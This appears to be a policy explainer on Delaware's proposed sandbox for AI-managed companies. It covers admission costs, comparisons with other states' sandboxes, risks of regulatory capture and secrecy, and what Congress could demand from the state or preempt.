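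The agency that enforces a rule must agree to any exemption from it, and the committee has to accept a refusal. This veto makes it harder for the committee to favor a particular company. But an agency that is close to the businesses it licenses might use the veto to protect them from AICs. Human brokers, for example, would have reason to oppose an exemption for Alder. Established firms outside the program would then benefit from the reduced competition.

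Delaware also cannot exempt anyone from federal law or the laws of other states. Alder could broker warehouses without a license in Delaware, which has about a million residents, but not in Pennsylvania. A Delaware exemption may therefore be worth very little for software that a company sells nationwide.

That could change, because section 8012(c) lets the committee make agreements with other state, federal and foreign regulators under which Delaware's participants could operate elsewhere. Such agreements would make admission more valuable, so rejected companies would lose more. They could also let Delaware recognize companies that other jurisdictions have authorized, which would bring in more competitors.

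### What it would cost to take part

For a company that wants an agent to run a business, the realistic alternative to an AIC is an ordinary Delaware LLC. The LLC is cheaper in every respect, but most of the differences are small.

| Cost or condition | AIC under the draft | Ordinary Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tax | $1,000 | $300, the long-standing rate |
| Application fee | Based on the program's costs; no figure yet | None |
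| Official approval | Committee vote for each innovation | None beyond a routine filing |
| Registered agent | Must serve more than 50 other entities | May be the LLC itself, if it has a Delaware office |
| Minimum capital | Secretary of state decides | None |

The extra $700 in tax would not deter a serious business. A person with no company would pay a little more, $1,300 a year in total, because only entities may apply. That person would have to form an LLC to own the AIC and pay tax on both.

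The registered agent rule is also a minor cost for AICs. The agent must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so an AIC could not act as its own agent or appoint a friend with an office in Wilmington. But Delaware has many firms that do this work for thousands of companies, typically for a few hundred dollars a year or less. The rule would mostly shut out new firms that wanted to specialize in serving AICs. This gives existing registered agents a small amount of protection from competition, which has nothing to do with AI investors.

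The application fee is harder to predict. It must roughly reflect what the state spends on implementing, administering and enforcing the program, so Delaware could not set it high just to raise revenue or keep people out. But if applicants had to cover the whole cost, the fee would depend on how many of them there were. If the program cost $600,000 to run, the state would need $6,000 from each of 100 applicants, but $50,000 each if there were only 12, and a fee that high would discourage small firms from applying. The draft doesn't promise refunds to companies that the committee rejects, and a startup that changed its plans might have to apply and pay again.

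The minimum capital could matter far more than all of these, because an AIC can never spend that money on the business. If the minimum was $1 million, the money earned 4% interest, and the startup's investors expected a 15% return, tying it up would cost about $110,000 a year. Alder would then be worse off than Birch, since its exemption saves it only $90,000. If the minimum was $100,000, the cost would fall to about $11,000, well below what the exemption saves.

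A large technology company could meet the same $1 million minimum much more easily, because it probably keeps that much cash on hand anyway. If the committee required both the applicant and its AIC to hold the minimum, a startup would need $2 million that it could not spend. A high minimum would therefore give wealthy companies the advantage Comer describes, even if officials treated every applicant fairly.

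Delaware could reduce that advantage without leaving victims worse off if it set the minimum according to risk, or let small firms replace part of the cash with insurance. The current draft would not count insurance toward the cash requirement.

### How Texas and Utah choose participants

Texas's AI sandbox has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) allows any "person" to apply and does not require applicants to form a company in the state. An applicant must describe its AI system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it would deal with any harm, and prove that it complies with federal AI rules. The law does not mention an application fee or minimum capital.

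That makes the Texas program easier to apply to than Delaware's would be, but getting in may be no easier. In Texas, the Department of Information Resources and every agency that would normally regulate the business must approve the test. In Delaware, an agency could refuse to waive its own rule but could not keep the applicant out of the program. The Texas sandbox law also sets no deadline for decisions and no standard that an application must meet. A Texas official who wanted to favor a company would have at least as much freedom to do so as one in Delaware.

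Texas participants may test for up to 36 months, and the department can extend a test for good cause. Neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish them for breaking a waived rule during the test. Delaware's plan offers a shorter test but more protection, since it would create a new type of company and limit what its owner owes to people who sue, which the Texas law does not do. Delaware can reasonably ask for more money up front in return, at least from businesses that could do serious damage.

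Utah negotiates terms with each company under its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that reduce or waive specified penalties. An applicant must show that it has the technical skill to run the test, a plan to limit the risks, and enough money to meet its obligations. It must also show that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks. The original law limited each agreement to 12 months, with one 12-month extension.

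Utah's financial test is a useful alternative to a fixed minimum because it depends on what the company plans to do. A two-person startup with a harmless product could pass it without having $1 million. But Utah's individual negotiations, like Delaware's exemptions, can produce different terms for similar companies, and a firm with experienced lobbyists may get better ones.

A company that Delaware rejected could try Texas or Utah, though a waiver there would not excuse it from Delaware's rules. The Texas department must report the number of participants to the legislature every year, but Delaware's interim reports would be optional. If Delaware admitted only three companies, the public might not find out until the final report.

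### The advantage of going first

Participants would learn things that are hard to learn from outside the program, such as which tasks their agent handles badly, how much supervision it needs and what officials worry about. They might also win customers before their rivals could offer the same service. If Delaware later made the AIC permanent, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, they would start with experience that new entrants lacked.

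The draft limits this head start. When a participant's test ends, it must stop offering the innovation, normally within 60 days. It may still have obligations to existing customers, but its exemptions would end with its participation. If the legislature had not yet made the AIC permanent, Alder would have to shut down its AI-run brokerage or move the business to an ordinary company with a licensed broker. Birch, which had employed a broker all along, could keep operating and try to win Alder's customers.

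The program's expiry protects rivals more than supporters usually recognize, but only if the program actually expires. The participants would have the most to gain from an extension and the best evidence to offer the legislature, and they would probably ask lawmakers to let them keep operating in the meantime. An extension that covered only existing participants would turn a temporary test into something close to the lockout Comer fears.

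Other states could also reduce the advantage of the first companies in Delaware's program by copying the AIC. The Next Web noted that skeptics once doubted the corporation, the series LLC (an LLC divided into separately protected parts) and the public benefit corporation, and that other places then copied them. If Texas offered a similar type of company with cheaper admission, a firm that Delaware had turned away could form one there.

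### What happened in Britain's financial sandbox

Supporters argue that sandboxes help small companies compete. A large bank can afford lawyers to work out whether a new product is legal, while a startup may run out of money before it gets an answer. If a regulator lets the startup test its product under supervision, the startup can find out sooner and for less money.

The best evidence comes from the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016 for companies with new financial products. In the first two rounds, the regulator accepted only 50 of 146 applications, about one in three.

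Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that financial technology companies that entered a sandbox raised 15% more capital afterward than companies that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Participants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The regulator admitted companies in groups, so the researchers could compare those that had already entered with those that would enter later. They also compared participants with similar companies that never took part.

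Regulators choose promising companies that might have raised more money anyway, so it is sensible to compare early entrants with later ones. The later entrants also passed the regulator's screening, so the two groups should be fairly similar, although the companies that applied first may have been more ambitious or better prepared.

The researchers found signs that the sandbox worked by reducing regulatory costs and giving investors better information about the companies. High regulatory costs and a lack of information tend to be worse problems for young firms, which have no record for an investor to check. This supports the argument that a sandbox can help newcomers challenge established businesses.

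But the results also give Comer some support. If admission makes it easier to raise money, a rejected company has to compete with rivals that investors now prefer. The study measured the gap between companies inside and outside the sandbox. That gap could have grown because investors put new money into the industry, which would mean more competition overall, or because they moved money from outsiders to participants, which would mean that the regulator had helped to pick winners. The 15% figure alone doesn't show which happened.

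The effects would probably be smaller in Delaware. Many financial businesses in Britain cannot legally operate without the regulator's authorization, so getting into the sandbox could be a step toward entering the market. An AI-run logo business in Delaware needs no such authorization, so being admitted or rejected would affect it less. The British findings are more relevant to businesses like Alder's, which need a license to serve customers.

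Investors might also be less impressed by admission. An AIC would have to tell every customer that Delaware does not endorse its innovation, and the committee would lack a financial regulator's long experience of examining companies in its field. Investors might still treat approval as a good sign, because the committee would have looked at the company's finances and testing plan. But they would have to weigh that against the cash the company must set aside and the owner's duty to add more if the AIC runs short. Neither requirement was among the British sandbox's basic terms.

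Delaware could find out whether its program was shutting out small firms by publishing the size and age of each applicant, which ones it admitted and why it rejected the rest. The draft would let the committee publish this information but does not require it.

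## Industry influence and secrecy in the Delaware plan

Comer asked Delaware about industry involvement because he suspects that AI companies shaped the program to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. One AI company had an unusually prominent role, but there is no public evidence that it got any particular provision into the draft. The draft's secrecy rules would make it harder for the public to judge whether officials ran the program fairly, though they would not hide who wrote the draft.

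### Capture and consultation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. If a rule gives ten companies $1 million each and costs ten million people $1 each, the companies have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone else has reason to read the bill.

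But an industry can favor a rule that is good for everyone. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore use "capture" only for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Proving capture then means showing what the public interest required, that a rule departs from it, and that the industry worked for that departure.

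Ordinary consultation can look much like capture from the outside, since in both cases officials meet companies and then change the text. Clause (c) of the AIC draft, which protects owners of well-funded AICs from vicarious liability, is the provision most worth checking. If the clause first appeared after a company asked for it, and officials recorded no public reason for agreeing, that would be strong evidence of capture. If Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, added it on his own to settle an open question in agency law, it would not be capture even if companies liked it, though it could still be bad policy.

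### Who shaped the draft

The least visible contributor is Patibanda-Sanchez's working group, whose members the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission did not name in its annual report.

Finding out who they were may not require a congressional inquiry. Delaware's *Freedom of Information Act* (FOIA) treats a group as a public body if a public official appointed it and its job is to advise or make recommendations. The secretary's group seems to fit. If it does, the law required it to meet in public, with some exceptions, and to keep minutes showing who attended. However, legislators' emails are exempt from requests for the group's records.

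The Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* lists 15 members of the subcommittee that turned the group's ideas into a bill. They include three legislators, a lawyer from the attorney general's office, and Travis Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery. Norm Ai is not on the list, though six members, including the chair, Patrick Callahan, appear without an affiliation. Laster's court would hear most disputes over AICs, so he might have to interpret a law he helped prepare.

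Zeberkiewicz works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington law firm. Private corporate lawyers like him have long drafted Delaware's company statutes. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1987 that Delaware corporate law favors the state's lawyers as a result. A new kind of company whose disputes go to a Wilmington court would bring those lawyers work, whether or not it helped AI companies.

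Norm Ai's role is less clear. In their July Fortune article, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a partnership led by Norm Ai was developing the "framework for industry engagement with AICs." That could mean much less than writing the bill, and the draft was already about six weeks old when the article appeared. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* described the partnership as developing the whole initiative, and The Next Web reported that Norm Ai had helped design the plan. None of these accounts identifies a provision that the company wrote or requested.

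Other companies had opportunities to influence the plan. When Governor Meyer signed the resolution in July 2025, the state claimed on Delaware News that unnamed top West Coast technology firms were eager to take part. It also encouraged companies to contact the secretary's office. But Spotlight Delaware reported in June 2026 that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox.

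In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban asked for something similar, posting on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative. The exchange shows that the governor was happy to promote the plan to a wealthy investor, but Cuban's post could not have prompted the plan, because the legislature had passed the resolution ten months earlier.

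The draft also does not give Cuban what he described. Individuals could not apply, a committee would have to approve each company, and a stablecoin probably would not count as cash in the capital test.

Callahan and Allan Kyle, another member of the state's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which regulations applicants would want to avoid. If companies had pushed for the sandbox to escape a particular rule, the people preparing the bill would probably have known which one. But it is strange to create a power to waive state laws before anyone has identified one that needs waiving.

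### What Norm Ai could gain

A Stanford Law School biography of Nay calls Norm Ai, his compliance software firm, "the Regulatory AI company." The draft's logging, monitoring and reporting duties could all create customers for the firm.

The duties would also help people who sue an AIC, so they are weak evidence of capture. A requirement to buy a certified monitoring product that only one or two companies sold would be much stronger evidence. The draft contains no such requirement, but the Sandbox Committee could add conditions later.

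Several other provisions are hard to explain as favors to industry, because a lobbyist who controlled the text would probably have removed them. The draft presumes that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts, makes owners add capital when their companies run short, and lets the secretary order an AIC dissolved without going to court.

The Next Web objected that the plan's co-author would also run it. Patibanda-Sanchez would recommend whether to admit each applicant, chair the committee that decides, set the minimum capital and supervise the companies. If Norm Ai or one of its customers applied, she would be judging a business partner or its client. Delaware could reduce that concern by publishing the terms of the partnership, including whether either side pays the other, and by having another official handle those applications.

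### The state's interest in fees

Delaware already gets a third of its revenue from companies, and the sandbox would add almost nothing to that. Even 2,000 AICs, each paying the $1,000 annual tax, would bring in $2 million, about 0.1% of what the state collects from companies now. Larger gains would come later, if the AIC became permanent and popular. If one in ten of Delaware's roughly 1.65 million LLCs converted, the extra $700 a year from each would total about $115 million.

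This gives the state a reason to interpret the test results favorably. The official whose department registers companies chairs the committee that would recommend what to do after the sandbox.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, wanting fees does not make a state captured, because no company has to do anything to influence it. But the result can be similar, since Delaware has to please owners, who could form their companies elsewhere. The state's main protection against the temptation to favor them is its reputation, because a scandal involving AICs could drive away ordinary companies, which together pay far more than AICs would for years to come.

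### Who would hold the votes

Under the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, the governor and people he appoints would fill most of the Sandbox Committee's ten voting seats.

| Voting members | Votes | How they get the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | 1 | By office; the governor appoints the secretary |
| Lawyers licensed in Delaware | 2 | Governor appoints them |
| People with experience in AI | 2 | Governor appoints them |
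| Other individuals | 2 | Secretary of state appoints them |
| Attorney general | 1 | By office; voters elect the attorney general |
| Chief justice | 1 | By office |
| Chair of the AI Commission | 1 | By office; the commission elects its chair |

The first four rows add up to seven votes, and approving an application takes six. The governor's side could therefore admit a company over the objections of the attorney general, the chief justice and the commission's chair. The governor and secretary could also dismiss their appointees at any time, including after an unwelcome vote. The six appointees might disagree with each other, but they have little protection under the draft if they disagree with the people who chose them.

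The plan reserves no seat for a consumer advocate, an insurer or a small business. Industry would have some influence through the two AI experts, who could work for companies that might apply. It would have a little more through the AI Commission, since Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission* reserves three of the commission's 23 voting seats for people from private companies with AI experience.

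The attorney general is the member best placed to speak for consumers, and the AI industry has taken an interest in who holds that office. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new political group with links to the industry paid for an advertising blitz during the 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. This isn't evidence that the spending was related to AICs, and the office has since been willing to confront AI companies. Baker reported that by early November it had served the subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack.

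The chief justice's seat on the committee creates another difficulty. Lawsuits over AICs would go to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions can be appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. A chief justice who had voted to admit a company might have to step aside if its case reached the Supreme Court. Sending a designee to the committee would help only if the designee did not discuss the company's records with the chief justice, and the draft would allow them to discuss those records.

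### Conflicts of interest

The draft has no conflict-of-interest rules for the committee, but existing law provides much of what is missing. Delaware Code's *Laws Regulating the Conduct of Officers and Employees of the State* bars appointed members of state bodies, even unpaid ones, from deciding a matter in which they have a private interest. Knowingly breaking that rule is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

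Suppose one of the governor's AI experts earns $150,000 a year at Cedar, a firm that sells software for monitoring agents. If Cedar applied to the sandbox, she could not take part in the decision. She would probably also have to withdraw if a large Cedar customer applied.

Suppose the committee considers a rule requiring every AIC to use monitoring software. The rule would help Cedar and its competitors in the same way, and the law mainly covers decisions that affect a member's company differently from similar companies. The ban also applies to a "matter," which the law defines as an application, request or transaction, and a general rule may not be any of these. A broader duty to avoid substantial conflicts might still apply, but the expert could have a good argument that she may vote on the kind of rule that would help her employer most.

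The public might not know about her job at Cedar, because members disclose such interests confidentially. Delaware's legislature could require committee members to disclose their AI interests publicly and to stay out of rulemaking that would clearly benefit their employers. These requirements should also cover the chief justice, who is subject to separate judicial ethics rules instead of the state conduct law.

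### Decisions without appeal

Delaware normally lets people challenge what state agencies do. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Procedures* chapter provides for public comment and judicial review. Anyone harmed by an unlawful regulation can ask a court to declare it invalid, under the Code's *Judicial Review* provisions. A party that loses an individual case has 30 days to appeal, according to Counsel Stack's *Review of case decisions*.

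The AIC draft would remove the public's right to comment on the sandbox committee's rules before they are adopted, and a company's right to appeal if the committee rejects or expels it. The secretary could issue emergency rules alone, though they would lapse after 60 days unless the committee adopted them.

Delaware already has such exclusions. A Delaware judge dismissed a prisoner's appeal because the same law does not allow appeals from the Department of Correction's decisions. But prison discipline is a poor model for deciding which businesses may ignore a licensing requirement.

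The case for keeping courts out of a short experiment is strongest for emergency suspensions. An appeal could take a year, half the length of a full test, and a company that officials wanted to stop could keep operating during the delay. The case is weaker for admissions, because a rejected company could sue without holding up anyone else's test.

The ban on appeals mostly hurts companies, which counts against the theory that industry wrote the draft. But it would help a favored company, because rivals could not easily challenge its admission or exemptions. They might still bring a constitutional claim, or ask a court to use an older power to correct serious legal errors by public bodies.

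The minimum capital amount might also be open to judicial review, because the secretary would set it under the company chapter and the draft exempts only rules adopted under the sandbox chapter. If she set it by regulation, she might have to take public comment first. But she could argue that setting the amount is a decision about running the sandbox, which the draft also protects from review. Since the amount matters so much to both victims and small firms, the legislature should require public comment on it.

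### What the public could see

Section 8011 of the draft exempts from FOIA any record that officials obtain from an applicant or participant while running the sandbox. Committee members, including the four nonvoting legislators, would have to keep these records confidential. A legislator who read an alarming incident report could not describe it to colleagues about to vote on extending the program.

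Quinn wrote that the exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's promise to test AI-run businesses "in daylight."

Some information would still be public. Every AIC's name would have to include "AIC" or the phrase it stands for, so anyone could search the state's register for AICs and read their certificates. Section 8011 probably would not cover the committee's approval orders, which would list exemptions, because the committee would write them rather than obtain them from a company.

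The draft also leaves Delaware's open-meeting law in place. The committee could discuss confidential records in private, but it would have to vote in public and record how each member voted. If it broke these rules, a citizen could ask the Court of Chancery to void the decision, though the law would not allow a challenge to the decision's merits.

An AIC would have to make its disclosures to business customers before any deal, so they would learn more than the public. But a clinic considering the scheduling software could not use FOIA to find out whether five other clinics had complained about it. Those clinics would be free to tell it, but it would have to know which ones to ask.

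Under the draft, officials could share companies' records with other state agencies, federal agencies, some foreign regulators, grand juries and the state's auditor or inspector general. This is a safeguard against a committee that hides its mistakes, since an auditor could compare what companies reported with what officials did about it. But the draft does not require officials to share the records, and it does not list committees of the state legislature among the recipients.

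The committee would have to publish only the final report, which would have to include findings and recommendations but would not have to include the number of applicants, the reasons for rejections or a list of incidents.

### The case for confidentiality

An applicant would have to explain how its agent works and what could go wrong. If competitors could read the application, few companies would apply, and those that did would reveal as little as possible. Publishing an agent's security flaws could also help criminals exploit them. Officials will learn more from failed tests if companies don't fear that every report will end up in the news.

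Delaware's FOIA already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, so § 8011 is not needed to keep them from competitors. If someone disputes the withholding of a record, the agency has to justify it. The new exemption would mainly matter for information that is embarrassing but not commercially sensitive, such as an applicant's past convictions or an agent's repeated billing errors.

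Security flaws are a better reason for secrecy, because the existing exemptions are less certain to cover all of them. The legislature could add a specific exemption for them, at least until the company fixes them.

The argument about candor also has some merit, because officials will depend on participants to report what went wrong. American aviation handles a similar problem by letting pilots and others report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. Delaware could do the same with AICs. If the program had only three participants, readers might guess which one was responsible for an incident, but they would still learn what happened, such as an agent moving patient records to an unsecured server.

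## What Congress can demand from Delaware or forbid

The draft's confidentiality rules cover what companies submit to a sandbox that does not exist yet, so they would not keep Delaware's planning records from Comer. But a committee chair's letter is only a request, so Governor Meyer does not have to hand those records over. To compel an answer, Comer would need a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify.

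### From a request to an order

Meyer can ignore the letter without breaking any law. If he answers it, he has to be truthful, because the federal law against false statements covers committee investigations.

Committees often make a voluntary request before issuing a subpoena. The House Oversight Committee invited one witness to testify in April 2025 and subpoenaed him about two weeks later. Its chair can issue a subpoena without a committee vote, so Comer could have sent one to Meyer the day after the November 9 deadline.

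Enforcing a subpoena takes much longer. The full House can vote to hold someone in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. Contempt is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, but prosecutors may decline to bring charges. The House can also ask a court to order compliance. In theory, the House could have its own officers arrest the person, though neither chamber has done that since the 1930s.

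Comer doesn't have time to enforce a subpoena. A House subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it, as a federal appeals court noted in 2008 when the House sought to question officials from George W. Bush's White House. If Comer subpoenaed Meyer in December, Meyer could challenge its validity and wait for it to expire on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins.

### The need for a legislative purpose

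The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court treats the power to investigate as part of the power to make laws, so a committee may seek only information that could help Congress legislate.

In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a labor organizer who had refused to tell a House subcommittee which of his past associates had been Communists, because the subcommittee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court described the power to investigate as broad but wrote that Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure."

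*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) arose after House committees subpoenaed President Trump's financial records from his banks and accounting firm. The Court told judges to examine demands for a president's papers more closely. They should consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had explained its purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. That test protects the presidency from a rival branch of the federal government. Meyer could ask for a similar test on behalf of a state, but the decision does not require courts to agree.

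Comer's warning about federal legislation would help him here because it identifies a law that the investigation might lead to, even though it also sounds like a threat to Delaware. His request for safety assessments is relevant to such a law, since Congress could use estimates of how often AI agents cause harm to decide who should pay for it.

The request about industry involvement is easier to challenge. Congress can read the draft bill without knowing who suggested each clause, and Delaware could argue that Comer mainly wants to embarrass its officials. Comer could answer that Congress needs to know whether companies are writing state AI programs for themselves before it decides how much to leave to the states. That purpose is reasonable, but it would more easily justify a request for the companies' proposals and the state's replies than a request for every internal email.

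### Whether a court would make a governor comply

The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can enforce a subpoena against a sitting governor over a state's own policymaking. Under the Court's anticommandeering rule, Congress may not order state officials to carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court used that rule to strike down a requirement that local police run background checks on gun buyers. The decision expressly left open whether Congress may require states only to provide information.

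In 2016, the House Science Committee subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts over their investigations of ExxonMobil. Both refused to comply, arguing that Congress had no authority to supervise state law enforcement. The committee issued new subpoenas the next year but never took the attorneys general to court, so the dispute did not settle whether they had to comply.

Congress did better in 2023, when Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, sued to stop the House Judiciary Committee from questioning a former prosecutor in his office. A federal judge refused to block the subpoena, finding that the committee had valid legislative purposes, including an interest in how the office used federal money. The two sides settled before an appeals court ruled on the merits, and the former prosecutor sat for a deposition. Comer has not identified any federal money in the sandbox,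 so he would probably have to rely on Congress's power over interstate commerce.

In May 2026, Delaware lost a fight over a subpoena from the executive branch when a federal appeals court ordered the state's Department of Labor to give employment records to Homeland Security investigators, according to State of Delaware News' *Delaware Leaders Respond to Third Circuit's Order* (2026). Meyer responded by criticizing "federal overreach into state governments." The ruling shows that being a state agency is not a complete defense to a federal subpoena. It does not settle Comer's case, because he would be asking for a governor's deliberations about a possible law, not for records about private employers.

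### What Comer's earlier demands produced

Comer has had more success with governors when he offered them a public hearing. In April 2025 he asked the Democratic governors of New York, Illinois and Minnesota to testify about their states' limits on cooperation with immigration enforcement. Kathy Hochul, JB Pritzker and Tim Walz testified together that June and spent most of a day defending those policies before a national audience.

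Answering can create a different risk, because the committee may accuse the person who answered of lying. A subcommittee of Comer's committee subpoenaed former New York governor Andrew Cuomo in 2024 over COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes, interviewed him and later accused him of lying to it. In an April 2025 letter, Comer renewed a request that the Justice Department prosecute Cuomo, who denied lying. Delaware's lawyers would have good reason to check any reply closely, particularly a statement about which companies helped with the draft.

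### Delaware's response and the next chair

Meyer's office told the technology site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter, according to TechSpot. By early December 2026, almost four weeks after the deadline, there was no public sign that Delaware had responded further or given the committee documents. The state may have replied privately, as recipients of such letters often do.

After Robert Garcia takes over the committee in January, Comer will still be able to write letters but will no longer be able to issue subpoenas. A federal statute lets any seven members of the committee request information from federal agencies, but it does not apply to states.

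No public comment on the AIC from Garcia or any other congressional Democrat had appeared by early December either. Sprunt reported that Garcia has been preparing to investigate Trump allies, including Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump, Jared Kushner and Stephen Miller. He also has a political reason to leave a Democratic governor alone.

Democrats may still care about the liability question. Casar and other House Democrats, 19 in all, wrote a letter about the hacking incidents calling for the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). They also asked what regulation would prevent another incident. They could reasonably ask who would pay if an AIC's agent caused a similar one.

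Garcia could pursue that question without confronting Meyer by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and studies programs for Congress, to compare the sandboxes in Delaware, Texas and Utah. The House Science Committee (2026) has already written to the GAO about the growing number of federal and state AI rules. The study would be less help in finding out who asked for clause (c), because the GAO could not simply order Delaware to release its drafts.

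### What Congress could forbid

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can regulate nearly any business that operates across state lines, and almost every AIC would. But it cannot tell a state legislature which laws to pass or reject.

The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court struck down the federal law because it gave orders to state legislatures, but said Congress could regulate sports betting directly. To preempt state law, a federal statute has to regulate private people and businesses, not the states themselves.

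The wording of a federal law against AICs would therefore matter a great deal. Congress might consider either of these rules:

- No state may authorize a company whose manager is an AI agent.
- No company may do business across state lines with an AI agent as its manager.

A court would probably strike down the first, which closely resembles the sports betting law. The second regulates companies, so Congress could probably enact it. Delaware could still create AICs, but they could legally do very little business. A bill that restricted state AI initiatives themselves, as Comer's warning suggested, could conflict with *Murphy*.

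Courts look at what a law does as well as how Congress phrases it. A 1978 statute bars states from enforcing their own rules on airline prices, routes and services. In *Murphy*, the Court explained that this statute is valid because it gives airlines a right to operate free of those rules. A ban on authorizing AICs would be hard to defend on that ground, because it would only stop Delaware from offering private parties a right, without giving them one.

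The second rule would also cover an ordinary LLC run by software, which people can already form if Bayern and Nay are right. In that case, a federal law aimed only at AICs would push owners toward LLCs, which have fewer safeguards. But the broader rule might shut down experiments like Andon Market, unless Congress defined "manager" narrowly enough to exclude an agent that works under a human-run company.

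### Federal rules on liability and competition

Congress could answer the liability objection without banning anything by making the owner of any company managed by an AI agent liable for harm the agent causes, regardless of state law. The hospital patients with $20 million in losses could then sue the AIC's owner directly. They would not have to prove that the owner was careless or argue about how much capital the owner had to add.

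Congress reduced vicarious liability in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, which protects car rental companies from state laws that made them pay for their customers' accidents just because they owned the cars. The companies remain liable for their own negligence. Clause (c) of the Delaware draft would treat the owners of well-funded AICs similarly. Federal appeals courts have upheld the Graves Amendment as a regulation of interstate commerce, and a law that increased owners' liability could rest on the same power.

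A federal liability rule would not solve the problem of an owner, such as Harbor LLC, that has too little money to pay damages. Congress could address this by requiring AICs to carry insurance if they do business across state lines. Most interstate trucking companies that haul ordinary freight for hire must already carry at least $750,000 of liability coverage. But that minimum has not risen since the 1980s, and a fixed federal minimum for AICs could also become outdated.

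Another condition could require companies to identify the people behind them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury Department. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so Harbor's investors would not have to report. Congress could restore the requirement for any company that owns an AIC. This would help investigators more than victims, because the reports are not public and do not make anyone liable.

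The competition objection is harder for Congress to address. Congress could not order the Sandbox Committee to admit small firms, because that would be telling state officials how to run a state program. It could offer Delaware federal money in exchange for fair admission rules, but the state could refuse. Federal antitrust law would also be of limited use, because it generally lets a state restrict competition as its own policy. That protection is weaker when people active in the industry control a state board. The AIC draft would give only two of ten votes to members chosen for their AI experience, so a challenger would need to show that other committee members were also active in the industry.

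### The federal measures already on the table

Most federal efforts to limit state AI laws have targeted states that regulate AI too strictly. Comer objects that Delaware would be too permissive, so these measures mostly wouldn't apply to the AIC.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws, withhold some broadband money from states that have them, and recommend a federal law to preempt them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Delaware has not enacted its plan, so the task force has nothing to challenge there yet. Even after enactment, the AIC would be an odd target because it gives businesses an extra option, and its logging and disclosure duties would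 burden only companies that chose to join.

A draft House bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill probably would not cover the AIC legislation, which concerns using an AI agent to run a company, not developing the model behind it. A broader ban on state AI regulation could work against Comer's aims. If it canceled the AIC's special duties but left ordinary company law alone, owners might keep the liability shield without the safeguards Delaware had attached to it.

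A bill that restricted state AI laws generally could help the companies Comer is worried about. He suspects the AI industry of using Delaware to avoid liability, and the law professor Zephyr Teachout argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have pushed for a federal moratorium on state enforcement.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) would regulate developers. The FRONTIER Act originally proposed audits and transparency reports for them (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A shop that rented an agent to run an AIC would not normally be a frontier developer, so the bill would affect the agent's supplier.

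Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two rival proposals in early December. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could delay AICs' access to new agents, but it would not change what an AIC's owner owes people the company harms.

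The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing Comer's liability objection. It would make frontier developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the hospital chain's scheduling agent ran on such a model, clause (c) would protect the AIC's owner, but the patients might be able to collect from the developer, which would usually have far more money than the AIC. The owner would still have little financial reason to supervise the agent, unless the developer could make the owner share the cost. The Act also might not help people harmed by an agent from a smaller developer.

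None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3. Any that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass. Delaware's legislators could therefore vote on the AIC before they know whether Congress will set its own rules for who pays when an AI agent causes harm.
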